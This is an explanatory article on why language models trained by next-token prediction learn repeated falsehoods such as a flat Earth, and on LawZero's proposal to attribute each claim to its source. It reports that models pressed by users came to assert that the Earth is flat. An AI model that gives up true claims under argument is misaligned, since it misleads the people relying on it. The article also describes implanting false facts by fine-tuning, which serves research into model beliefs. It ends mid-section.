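# How language models learn repeated falsehoods, and whether recording who said them prevents it

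## What it means for a model to repeat, report or assert a falsehood

A language model is a computer program that generates text by estimating which word is likely to come next. Developers train it on an enormous collection of human writing, a good deal of which is false. Some false claims appear in that writing many times, and a model can learn to state them as fact because they are repeated. Researchers disagree about how to prevent this. One proposal is to rewrite the training text so that each claim comes with a record of who made it.

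The proposal comes from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, and from LawZero, the nonprofit where he is scientific director. He explained it in an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded on April 16, 2026, for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. If a system comes across somebody saying that the Earth is flat, Bengio said, it has observed a fact about that person, who says the Earth is flat and perhaps believes it. Even if a great many people say so, the claim need not be likely, because a better explanation may be that they belong to a group that shares a false belief for psychological and cultural reasons, as human groups often do. Bengio compared the system to a psychologist, who wants to know why someone said something and doesn't simply take their word for it.

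People might say that the planet is flat because it is flat, or because it is round and has a flat-Earth community living on it. Counting the speakers gives little evidence about which is true, but everything else people know about the planet favours the second explanation.

Bengio was describing how Scientist AI, a system LawZero plans to train, should reason, not reporting a result. He said that ordinary language models instead answer any question with what a person would say. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* similarly explains that a language model assigns probabilities to the words that might follow its input, so a high probability does not mean that the claim in the input is likely to be true.

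### How developers train a language model

The first and largest stage is pretraining, which produces a "base model" through next-token prediction. The developer shows the model the opening of a document, and the model gives a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining runs through billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

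Nothing in that procedure checks whether a sentence is true. An astronomy textbook may continue "The Earth is" with "round" and a post on a flat-Earth forum may continue it with "flat", and a good predictor has to get both right. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a pretrained model to an author who has to model the psychology of many characters. Predicting a forum thread means simulating the people in it, including their goals and ways of writing. Prediction also takes knowledge, since a model needs some grasp of multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28. The same base model can therefore contain sound astronomy and also imitate a flat-Earther convincingly.

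*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) distinguishes two ways a model can be wrong. Asked for 1241 × 123, the early model GPT-3 answered 14812, which is off by a factor of about ten. It had not learned multiplication well enough, and better training should help. The training objective rewards other false answers because they are likely continuations given the training text. The paper calls these "imitative falsehoods", and getting better at predicting the same text won't stop a model from producing them.

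Few people use a base model directly. Developers first turn it into an assistant through post-training. This includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises those they don't. At Anthropic, developers give the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and reinforce helpful and accurate replies. Marks and colleagues, who work there, describe this as mostly selecting and refining one of the many characters that pretraining made available, though they are unsure how complete that account is.

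If they are roughly right, an assistant's answer that the Earth is round is weak evidence about what the model learned from flat-Earth posts during pretraining. Later training may have selected a character who knows the Earth is round without removing the flat-Earther character, which some prompts could still elicit.

### Four things a model can do with a falsehood

A model can continue a text that contains the sentence "The Earth is flat", report who believes it, assert it, or rely on it when answering a question about something else. These prompts and answers are invented examples.

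| What the model does | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Continues a text | Complete this forum post: "Open your eyes, the Earth is" | "flat, and every pilot knows it." |
| Reports who holds the claim | What shape do flat-Earthers think the planet has? | "They think it is a flat disc." |
| Asserts the claim | What shape is the Earth? | "The Earth is flat." |
| Relies on the claim | Could a strong telescope on the beach show me a rowing boat 200 km out? | "Yes, if the air is clear enough." |

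Continuing the post and reporting the flat-Earthers' view are both correct responses to the user's requests. Someone who studies conspiracy theories needs a model that can do both. The telescope answer is right only if the sea does not curve, but it never mentions the shape of the planet, so a test that searched for the words "the Earth is flat" would miss it.

Asserting a sentence, unlike continuing a text or reading one aloud, commits the speaker to believing it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether language models recognize this difference using Moore's paradox, as in "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves can be true at once, but nobody can sensibly assert them together. The researchers told 12 models about a speaker called Robin and asked whether what she said made sense. In one version, Robin sincerely says that the side gate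 is closed but that she doesn't believe it. In the other, a teacher has asked her to read a line from her worksheet aloud and add her own comment, so she reads "The side gate is closed" and says she doesn't believe it.

Reading aloud raised the models' acceptance of the odd sentence by an average of 53 percentage points when they reasoned step by step first, and by 40 when they did not. The same change raised acceptance of an ordinary coherent sentence by only 6 and 15 points respectively, so the classroom setting alone does not explain the effect. The models do distinguish asserting from reciting, but this result concerns only how they judge other speakers. When Zheng and colleagues asked which states of mind could lie behind a sentence, the models' answers did not match what the same models would say in those states of mind. The reasoning traces suggest that the models were recalling the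 paradox as textbook knowledge. A model can have this kind of knowledge of the difference between asserting and reciting without applying it to its own output.

Philosophers still dispute whether a model can vouch for anything. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) avoids the dispute by using "endorsement" to mean output that presents a proposition as true, regardless of what, if anything, lies behind it. A model needs to do no more than that to assert something. Context still matters, because a model that writes a short story in which a character insists the Earth is flat has only continued a text. The same words become an assertion when the model answers in its own role to a user who wants to know the Earth's shape.

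Models can also confuse reporting with asserting in a less expected direction, by judging whether a claim is true when they should report who believes it. If a user writes that they believe the Earth is flat and then asks whether they believe it, the right answer is yes. Models often fail to confirm a user's stated belief when the claim is false, and *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) examines why. The models may lack the ability, or they may be answering whether the Earth is flat instead. In one model, the researchers reduced the attention (the mechanism that sets how much each part of the input counts) given to the claim while the model was producing its answer. Accuracy at confirming the user's belief partly recovered, but accuracy at checking the truth of the same claim did not rise. This fits the idea that fact-checking interferes with reporting,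 although one model is thin support. The result is still relevant to Bengio's plan, which needs a system that keeps "this person says it" apart from "it is so", because models with ordinary training can mix the two up even when the prompt shows who made the claim.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models that assert a false claim also rely on it. The researchers implanted false facts in models, in one method by fine-tuning them on tens of thousands of artificial documents written as if the fact were true. One of the facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F (the real figure is 350 °F). A model that had only learned a phrase might repeat the number when asked for it, so the researchers also set tasks that depend on the number without naming it: writing code for a smart oven, listing safety rules for a commercial bakery kitchen, and estimating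 what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. The fine-tuned models often used the false temperature in these tasks, which is a more serious error than repeating it when asked.

### What counts as a belief, and why one answer is weak evidence

It is convenient to say that a model "believes" a falsehood, but the word needs a testable definition. In the behavioural sense, a model believes that the Earth is flat if it consistently answers as though it were, over many questions about the planet's shape and about things that depend on it, such as telescopes, time zones and flight times. The belief rate is the share of test questions that a model answers as though the falsehood were true. This behavioural measure leaves open whether anything inside the model should be called a belief. Marks and colleagues talk freely about the beliefs of the Assistant character, but warn that ascribing beliefs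 to the underlying model may be fraught.

Is there enough consistency in models' answers for the word to be useful? Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found a way to check. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a given player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which way the result of a social-science experiment went. For every case they put 16 different prompts to the model. Some asked for a probability, some for a decision and some for a bet. They then supposed that a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision on prompt j the assumed link is

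logit Pr(yes on prompt j) = α_j + β_j · logit(z)

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The fitted number α_j captures how readily that prompt draws a "yes", and β_j how sharply the answer depends on the belief. If a model's answers did not hang together, no value of z would predict them.

Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and explained roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. None of the cases involved a popular misconception, so the study doesn't show whether the method works for claims such as that the Earth is flat. It does support inferring a model's belief from many answers, with each answer treated as a noisy measurement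 of z. A probability that a capable model states outright is a fairly good measurement.

A single answer can be badly misleading about whether a model believes a false claim. Slocum and colleagues trained models to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law, when it actually follows an inverse square law. Such a model used the false law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers gave it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong with the text, it correctly identified the law as false.

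Sokol and colleagues got a similar reversal about the flat Earth within single conversations. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4o began by rejecting the claim. The researchers offered no evidence about the planet. They argued that the models were relying on scientific authorities they could not check for themselves, and kept pressing until the models produced sentences such as "The Earth is flat." These are selected examples from October 2025, so they don't show how often this happens, and some models from the following February kept rejecting the claim for longer. The opening and closing replies contradict each other, and neither alone would be a fair summary of the model. Some replies are hard to classify even with the whole conversation. Under similar pressure about the Moon landings, one model called it "reasonable" to accept the user's claim that they were fake, but didn't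 itself say that they were.

### The two questions

To test whether repeating a false claim in training causes a model to assert it, a researcher has to vary how many training documents contain the claim, keep the rest of the training the same, and see whether the model becomes more likely to assert the claim or rely on it. Getting better at continuing flat-Earth posts would not count, because any model trained on more of them should improve at that, and the improvement would not be a fault.

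To test whether recording who made a claim prevents a model from learning a falsehood, researchers can compare models trained on the same claims with and without that record. Recording the source succeeds if the model can still identify who holds the claim but does not assert it or reason from it, across questions varied enough to show a consistent pattern. A low rate of assertion is not enough, because a developer could achieve that by deleting every flat-Earth post from the training text, which might also remove the information that some people believe the Earth is flat.

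## Why next-token training favours a claim that is repeated often

A model trained on more copies of a false claim should give that claim a higher probability. This follows from the pretraining loss alone.

### The loss and where it is lowest

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to minimize the cross-entropy loss. For each prediction, the training program adds −log q to the loss, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 99% adds 0.01 and a probability of 1% adds 4.6, so confident mistakes increase the loss sharply.

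The same opening words can lead to different continuations in different documents. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, uses the example "She is excellent at her role as a", which "doctor", "lawyer" or "mother" might follow. He groups the training examples by context, meaning the words before the predicted token. Write π_j for the share of examples with context j, p_j(z) for the fraction of those examples in which token z comes next, and q_j(z) for the model's probability. The average loss is

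loss = −Σ_j π_j Σ_z p_j(z) log q_j(z)

which splits into two parts:

loss = H + Σ_j π_j Σ_z p_j(z) log( p_j(z) / q_j(z) )

The first part, H, is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the model's weights. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and equals zero only when q_j(z) = p_j(z) for every context and every token. The loss is therefore lowest when, for each context, the model gives every token a probability equal to its share of the continuations in the data.

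With only two continuations, calculus gives the same answer. If "flat" follows in a fraction a of cases and the model gives it probability q, the loss is −a log q − (1 − a) log(1 − q). Its slope is zero where a/q = (1 − a)/(1 − q), which means q = a. The loss depends on how often each continuation occurs and the probability the model gives it, not on whether it is true.

Real models only approach this minimum. Thrampoulidis points out that a model with finite weights cannot give exactly zero probability to words that never follow a context. Most long passages also occur only once, so an exact context rarely has a useful count. The rule still holds for any group of contexts that the model cannot distinguish. If a thousand different posts lead to the same internal state just before the word "flat" or "round", the model has to make the same prediction for all of them, and the best prediction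 matches how often each word follows across all thousand. If the model can distinguish them, it can make a different prediction for each kind of post.

### A counting example

Suppose that 900 passages in the training text continue "The Earth is" with "round" and 100 continue it with "flat", and that the model cannot distinguish the passages. Training loss is then lowest when the model gives "flat" a probability of 100/1,000, or 10%. In the table, the number of false passages increases while the number of true passages stays at 900.

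| "Round" passages | "Flat" passages | Best probability for "flat" | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 10% | round |
| 900 | 900 | 50% | tie |
| 900 | 8,100 | 90% | flat |

Training penalises a model for giving a true claim a higher probability than its frequency in the corpus. With the mixture in the first row, a model that gives "flat" a probability of 10% has an average loss of 0.33. A model that gives it only 1% is more accurate about the planet's shape but has a higher loss, 0.47.

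The probability of "flat" rises smoothly as copies are added, but the most likely answer changes from "round" to "flat" at 900. Greedy decoding always outputs the most probable token, so a user would see "round" every time with 899 false passages and "flat" every time with 901. If the program instead samples tokens in proportion to their probability, one answer in ten is already "flat" in the first row. Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding in the main task of TruthfulQA, their test of common misconceptions. On such a test, a falsehood could gain a lot of probability without changing any answer.

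Collecting more text from the same sources doesn't change the best probability for "flat". A hundred times as much text would contain about 90,000 "round" passages and 10,000 "flat" ones, so the best probability would still be 10%. The extra text only makes the estimate more precise. The share of "flat" typically strays from its long-run value by about one percentage point in a random sample of 1,000 passages, and by about a tenth of a point in a sample of 100,000. If 90% of the passages in the sources are "flat", extra text brings the model closer to 90%. To change that probability, the developer has to change the mixture or give the model a way to tell the passages apart.

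### Adding the author

Prompts usually contain clues about who is writing, and a model can use them. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) illustrates this with an artificial encyclopedia. Three types of author, A, B and O, wrote equal parts of it, and each article followed the beliefs of its single author. A recurrent neural network, an older kind of language model, learned to produce articles that mostly read like the work of one type of author rather than an average of the three. Of its articles, 31% were consistent with type A, 33% with type B, and the remaining 36% only with type O.

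*SoK* (2023), a survey of what language models memorise, writes the probability of a text as a sum over authors, each weighted by how prevalent that author's style is in the model's output. The same sum applied to a prompt about the Earth is

P(flat | prompt) = Σ_k P(k | prompt) · P(flat | k, prompt)

where k runs over kinds of author. By Bayes' rule, the weight P(k | prompt) is proportional to P(k), the share of the training text that authors of kind k wrote, times P(prompt | k), the probability that such an author would write the prompt.

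In this example with invented numbers, the only authors are reference writers, who always write "round", and flat-Earthers, who always write "flat". A prompt in the style of a conspiracy forum is 50 times as likely to come from a flat-Earther, and one in the style of a textbook is 50 times as likely to come from a reference writer. The table gives the probability of "flat", with the number of "round" passages fixed at 900.

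| "Flat" passages | Prompt with no clue | Forum-style prompt | Textbook-style prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 85% | 0.2% |
| 900 | 50% | 98% | 2% |
| 8,100 | 90% | 99.8% | 15% |

Context makes a large difference. With a textbook-style prompt, "round" remains the most likely answer even when false passages outnumber true ones nine to one. But repetition raises the probability of the false answer in every column, because each new post increases the flat-Earthers' share of the text and therefore their weight in the prediction.

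Extra copies can also change what a given kind of author is likely to say. Suppose we add another 100 "flat" passages to the first row. If flat-Earthers write them, the probability of "flat" after the textbook-style prompt rises only from 0.2% to 0.4%. If reference writers write them, one reference passage in ten is wrong, and the probability after the same prompt rises to about 10%. A prompt with no clue gives 18% in both cases. A misconception that teachers and journalists repeat should therefore do more harm than a fringe belief with the same number of copies. A claim that spreads from a forum into newspapers raises both factors in the sum, the weight of the authors who make it and the chance that other authors make it too.

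How finely a real model distinguishes between authors has to be measured. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that models group sources with shared beliefs and similar styles, such as the BBC and the *New York Times*, and infer the group from the context. If so, cues such as formal prose give a model some protection against falsehoods, but not against those written in the same style.

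### The objection from coherence

The counting example leaves out the rest of the training text, which also affects how a model completes "The Earth is". A neural network uses the same weights for every prediction, and much other text depends on the planet's shape, including flight times, time zones, accounts of lunar eclipses, navigation manuals, satellite engineering and the many articles that debunk the flat Earth. Representing the planet as round helps a model predict all of this text, while a model that represented it as flat would need a separate exception for nearly every subject.

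The objection can be stated in terms of compression. A token to which the model assigns probability q takes −log₂ q bits to encode, so a model with a lower loss compresses its training text into a shorter file. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model minimises the length of its own description plus the length of the data encoded with its help. A false claim that conflicts with texts on physics and navigation, and with texts that debunk it, adds more to this total than an isolated false claim does.

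The objection does not contradict the derivation, because it concerns how the model extends what it has learned to new questions, where no count exists. Where the model can't tell contexts apart, the loss is still lowest when the probability it gives a claim equals the claim's share of occurrences. The sum over authors also suggests that the model could fit all the text in a simple way, by representing the planet as round and one kind of author as denying it.

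In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested part of the argument. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, and in another they followed a single false rule for each type of problem, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. He then compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of every wrong solution his error generator could produce. A model that only reproduced the training frequencies would score 50%.

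In a model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable weights), the correct solutions got 59% of the probability against random errors. Against the consistent false rule they got 48.8%, or 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. In larger models of up to about 3 billion parameters, trained on a related set of problems, their share against a consistent false rule stayed within one percentage point of 50%. Training filtered out some of the random errors but did not filter out the consistent false rules, except for one built differently, which got somewhat less of the probability. Krestnikov cannot explain that exception.

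Krestnikov found a similar result with real text. He trained models on an even mixture of true Wikipedia paragraphs and paragraphs in which he had consistently swapped names, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models gave the true version of a new paragraph a higher probability than the swapped version in only 46 to 49% of pairs. In the maths problems, changing the proportions alone was enough to favour the false rule. His smallest model scored the false solution above the correct one in 72% of pairs when the false rule supplied 60% of the training solutions, and in 90% of pairs when it supplied 80%.

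Most of these tests lack the conflict with other text that the objection relies on. Text that consistently calls France Japan has few internal contradictions. In a further experiment, Krestnikov came closer to the flat-Earth case by adding checks that tied the problems' answers to other areas of maths. The smallest model then scored the correct solution higher in 71% of pairs, up from 47% without the checks, and the 86-million-parameter model did so in about 60%, up from 51%.

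This partly supports the objection, but he had only the pairwise measure here. Where he could compare it with the stricter measure, it overstated the advantage of correct answers three- to fourfold. He also did not show that compression is the cause. When he made a false rule longer to describe, by having it store up to 64 constants, the models did not filter it out more strongly, and he withdrew his earlier claim that they would. So training does not penalise a claim just for being false, though it may penalise one that conflicts with other text in the corpus.

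If the narrower version is right, obscure falsehoods should be easier to teach than others. Suppose a few websites give the wrong year for the opening of a village bridge. Hardly any other text relies on the date, so which year the model learns should depend almost entirely on how often each one appears. A handful of wrong copies could outweigh the two or three pages that have it right.

Repetition should make a model believe some famous falsehoods more easily than others. The claim that the Earth is flat contradicts so much other text that it should need a far larger share of the corpus to become a model's default answer, even while the model gets very good at imitating flat-Earthers. Few texts outside biology and medicine depend on whether people use only 10% of their brains, so repetition should matter more for that claim unless debunking articles are common. Fame increases the number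 of copies and rebuttals, but the model's protection should come from how much else would have to be different if the claim were true. Flat-Earth writers weaken that protection a little when they offer their own explanations of eclipses and horizons, because their claims then form a more consistent system. Krestnikov's experiments don't settle any of these predictions, and he lists competing systems of real-world knowledge as an open problem.

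### The argument in 2021, and the evidence since

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues made what they called a speculative argument that larger versions of GPT-3 would keep repeating common misconceptions. Lin and colleagues made a similar argument about imitative falsehoods. Evans and colleagues also expected larger models to gain a better implicit understanding of what makes claims true, which a careful prompt or further training might bring out.

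One of their examples involves no misconception. When asked for the closest supermarket, GPT-3 answered that it was on the corner of Main Street and Elm Street. That answer might be right for somebody in an American town, where such street names are common, but it was wrong for the researchers in Oxford. A frequent continuation can be false because the person asking is in a different situation from most of the people who wrote the text.

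Lin and colleagues tested the argument in the same year with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The questions cover subjects from health and law to conspiracies and superstition. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. The largest models in a family were generally the least truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one about 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

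The mirror example also shows a weakness in the result. An answer counted as truthful if it stated nothing false, so a small model could score well by saying nothing useful. This cannot fully explain the result, because larger models also did worse when they only had to rate answers that the researchers supplied. The researchers had also tested 437 of the questions on the largest GPT-3 and kept the ones it did not consistently get right, which may have skewed the result. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced the model Gopher, acknowledges that this selection lowers GPT-3's score but notes that the same downward trend appears in the GPT-J, GPT-2 and T5 families.

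Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, looked at the amount of training instead of the size of the model. They tested eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using copies saved at different points in training, up to 300 billion tokens. Accuracy on the TruthfulQA questions fell as training went on, and fell faster in the larger models. The counting argument predicts roughly this, since training on more text from the same mixture should make a model imitate it better. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, also classifies the TruthfulQA result as "Unwanted Imitation".

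Scores need not fall as models get larger. Soon after the first release, Lin and colleagues added results for newer systems, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human feedback, and WebGPT, which could search the web. These methods improved the scores, although a large gap to the human participant remained. Developers now routinely post-train their models, so the early downward trend is best read as evidence about imitation on its own. It is weak evidence of how an assistant in 2026 will answer a question about the shape of the Earth.

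### Is likelihood any guide to truth?

In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) generalises the complaint about imitation, arguing that likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. It is not sufficient because a lie repeated a million times becomes probable but is still a lie. If a training corpus is filled with "The capital of France is Berlin", the model should raise the probability of "Berlin", which is correct by the standard of its training. Likelihood is not necessary because improbable things happen all the time, such as someone winning the lottery or being diagnosed with a rare disease.

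The loss derivation fully supports the claim about sufficiency. With 8,100 false passages, "flat" gets a probability of 90%, even though the planet is round. The lottery example is less convincing as an argument about necessity. A given ticket is unlikely to win, but once several newspapers have named the winner, a good predictor gives that name a high probability. The low probability before the evidence came in is no objection to using probabilities afterwards. The counting example supports the claim about necessity better, because "round" is true and gets only 10% in the last row.

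Even so, repetition can be useful evidence that a claim is true without being necessary or sufficient for its truth, just as fever is useful evidence of influenza. Lopez-Paz himself writes that "Paris is the capital of France" is probable because it is true. Repetition is good evidence when people wrote the sentence because it is true, but poor evidence when the repetition comes from advertising, copying or loyalty to a group. The cross-entropy loss treats all these repetitions the same way, so a model has to learn the difference from something else in the text.

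Lopez-Paz's alternative is to trust what stays the same across different conditions. People believe that Paris is the capital because encyclopedias, teachers, newspapers and friends all agree, and they would dismiss a claim that one very large source made and all the others contradicted. For a language model, he sketches a procedure:

1. Ask the model which perspectives could change the answer to a question.
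2. Have it answer from each perspective, with its reasoning.
3. Ask it what the answers have in common, and keep only that.
4. If they have nothing in common, have it decline to answer.

He reports no experiment with this procedure and acknowledges that evidence was limited for an earlier method that trained classifiers to rely on stable patterns.

A pilot, a surveyor and an astronomer all say that the Earth is round, but a flat-Earther disagrees. If all four perspectives are included, the procedure, read strictly, would have the model decline to answer. Somebody has to decide that the flat-Earther's perspective doesn't count, and Lopez-Paz concedes that nothing determines in advance which perspectives are admissible. The procedure would also accept the misconception that people use only 10% of their brains if a teacher, a journalist and a sports coach would all say it.

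Lopez-Paz recognises that one model's perspectives are not independent sources and cannot expose an error that runs through its whole corpus. He suggests consulting other models, looking up documents or running experiments. But other models may not be very independent either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. The study does not trace the shared mistakes to shared training text, but it does show that agreement among models can be a poor substitute for independent confirmation.

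Lopez-Paz thinks the main objection to his thesis is that scale will solve the problem, because with enough data a model would meet every pattern under every condition and need no separate principle. He answers that new conditions keep arising. The counting example gives another reason to doubt the objection, since a hundred times more text from the same mixture would not change the probability of "flat". More data would help only if it included something the old data lacked, such as measurements of the planet, texts that conflict with the false claim, or a reliable indication of who was speaking.

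## How a source-attributed dataset is meant to separate claimants from claims

LawZero proposes to convert ordinary text into a source-attributed dataset, to give a model a reliable record of who made each claim, where and when. It also proposes to replace next-token prediction with a different training target. The two changes affect repeated falsehoods in different ways.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that explains what it observes instead of imitating people or trying to please them. It would have a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which answers questions. Such a system would treat a forum post about the flat Earth as one more observation to explain. In a later talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio called the process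 needed to prepare the data a "truthification pipeline". The pipeline starts from the text that developers use to train today's leading models, including false claims. It turns each sentence that might be untrue into one that is certainly true by adding that somebody wrote it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design formally and calls the conversion "epistemic contextualization". According to LawZero's summary of *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, the conversion is one of two key ingredients. The other is a rule that keeps feedback about the consequences of the system's answers out of its training. LawZero's main concern is safety. It expects a model that imitates people to pick up their goals, so it wants the system to treat an expression of a goal as something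 to explain. The design treats false beliefs the same way.

### One flat-Earth sentence, step by step

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the conversion with a claim from the Flat Earth Society's list of frequently asked questions (FAQ), that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². In the flat-Earth account, this acceleration replaces gravity. Objects dropped near the ground appear to speed up at about that rate because the ground is rushing up to meet them. The table shows how the design handles the claim, with an invented example as the "other explanation".

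| Stage | What the system has at that stage |
|---|---|
| Raw text | The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². |
| Communication act | In 2025, the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². |
| Latent variable | Is it true that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²? |
| Other explanation | The society rejects gravity and needs another reason why things fall. |
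| Posterior | A probability that the claim is true, given all the records |

The system works only with statements that are either true or false. "Hello!" is neither, and "Red is the best color" only looks like a claim about the world. Adding a speaker turns such sentences into statements the system can use, because it is either true or false that Yoshua Bengio said "Hello!".

Each record in the dataset must be either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation gives a directly measured value, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named agent said something, along with the source, venue and date. The pipeline must file a record as a communication act unless it is clearly a factual observation. The FAQ sentence is therefore filed as a communication act, and the record is true because the FAQ does contain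 the sentence. A model can learn from it without learning anything false about the planet.

Whether the claim is true is then treated as a separate question. Statements about the world have their own format, which Bengio and colleagues call factual syntax. It covers verified facts and hypotheses whose truth nobody has observed. Such a hypothesis is a latent variable, a quantity the system has to infer from other things. A component called the Explainer generates latent variables that might account for a record, and another, the Predictor, estimates how probable each one is. Whenever a communication act asserts a claim, the Explainer has to include "this claim is true" among these variables. It may add others, such as the society's need for a substitute for gravity.

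In simplified form, the Predictor's probability for a record is

Pr(record) = Σ_z Pr(z) · Pr(record | z)

where z runs over the ways the suggested explanations could turn out, for example "the claim is false and the society needs a substitute for gravity". Nobody could sum over every possible explanation, so the Predictor averages over a small sample. To give the record a high probability, the Predictor has to put weight on some combination that would make the FAQ likely to contain the sentence. Each combination includes a verdict on the claim, so training adjusts the probability that the claim is true even though no record ever states whether it is. In his talk, Bengio described this as forcing the model to commit, at every step, on whether what the person said was true.

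Other records bear on the same variable. Instruments measure the acceleration of falling objects as about 9.78 m/s² at the equator and 9.83 near the poles, while a flat Earth that rose as a single piece would produce the same reading everywhere. The society's need for a substitute for gravity explains the FAQ equally well and doesn't conflict with the measurements. The posterior is a statement's probability after Bayes' rule has taken all the records into account. Bengio and colleagues have not built the system, but they expect the posterior for the FAQ's claim to be negligible because the claim doesn't fit most of the data.

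If a user asks the finished system how probable it is that a flat-Earther would write that the Earth is accelerating upward, the answer should be high. If the user instead asks, in factual syntax, how probable it is that the Earth is accelerating upward, the answer should be close to zero.

### Two changes that are easy to confuse

A developer could attribute every claim in the training text and still train an ordinary language model on it. Attribution accounts for much of the appeal of LawZero's idea, but the posterior comes from changing the training target. Text with or without attribution can be combined with either the ordinary target or the changed one, and the four combinations behave differently.

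| Training text | Training target | What the answer to "Is the Earth flat?" depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Unattributed | Next token | How often "flat" follows similar words |
| Attributed | Next token | How often "flat" follows similar words without a source, and how well the model keeps the two kinds of context apart |
| Attributed | Posterior | How well "the Earth is flat" explains all the records together |
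| Unattributed | Posterior | Nothing definite, because the records contradict each other |

The last row shows why LawZero needs attribution. Bayes' rule gives weight only to possible worlds that fit the observations. If the dataset listed both "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is not flat" as observed facts, no possible world would fit. But there are possible worlds in which one person said the first and another said the second. Bengio and colleagues therefore say that contextualization makes the learning problem well-posed.

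Attribution with next-token prediction takes fewer resources than the alternative, and it could achieve a lot if claims appear only with their sources. For example, if "flat" describes the Earth only after words such as "a flat-Earth forum stated in 2025 that", a model can learn to predict it there and nowhere else. But this depends on the model distinguishing attributed contexts from unattributed ones, which the training target doesn't require in every situation where it would help a user.

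Suppose, using invented numbers, that the corpus contains 900 attributed passages that call the Earth round, 100 attributed passages that call it flat, and only 10 statements without a source, all verified and all calling it round. A model that perfectly separates claimants from claims gives "flat" a probability of zero after a prompt that names no source. In the other rows, the model treats some of the attributed passages, chosen evenly, as though they had no source.

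| Share of attributed passages treated as bare | Passages that influence a bare prompt | Best probability for "flat" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 "round" | 0% |
| 1% | 19 "round", 1 "flat" | 5% |
| 10% | 100 "round", 10 "flat" | 9.1% |
| 100% | 910 "round", 100 "flat" | 9.9% |

Without any attribution, the model would give "flat" a probability of about 10%. If just one attributed passage in a hundred leaks, the probability returns to half that, because attributed text far outnumbers verified text. LawZero's default makes the imbalance worse by classifying nearly all text as communication acts. Fine-tuning experiments on Negation Neglect, in which models learn to treat claims as true despite labels marking them false, give reason to doubt that attribution would fully separate claimants from claims. However, those labels deny the claim, while attribution only names its source.

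Even a dataset that separates claimants from claims perfectly can lack unattributed statements about some facts. For example, every statement in the corpus about when a village bridge opened might be attributed to someone. Next-token training then gives the model no direct guidance on how to answer a question about the date that doesn't mention a source. The model might extrapolate well, for instance by learning that claims from reference books often reappear among the verified statements, or it might repeat the most common date. Experiments are needed to determine whether models learn to use sources in this way.

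Training toward a posterior is meant to fill this gap. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that is zero only when the Predictor's probability equals the posterior for every question in a fixed family, and positive otherwise. A frequent claim then gets a high probability only if its frequency is good evidence that it is true. The posterior also depends on a prior, the probabilities the system starts from. Bengio and colleagues suggest a broad prior that favours causal models with shorter descriptions.

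They argue that this preserves all the abilities of a language model. To predict the next word of the FAQ after "The Earth is constantly", one could query the Predictor for the probability that the FAQ continues with "accelerating", and do the same for every other word. Together, these probabilities would form an ordinary next-token prediction. The construction works in principle, but they have not tested whether a real training procedure would preserve these abilities.

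### When many reports count as one

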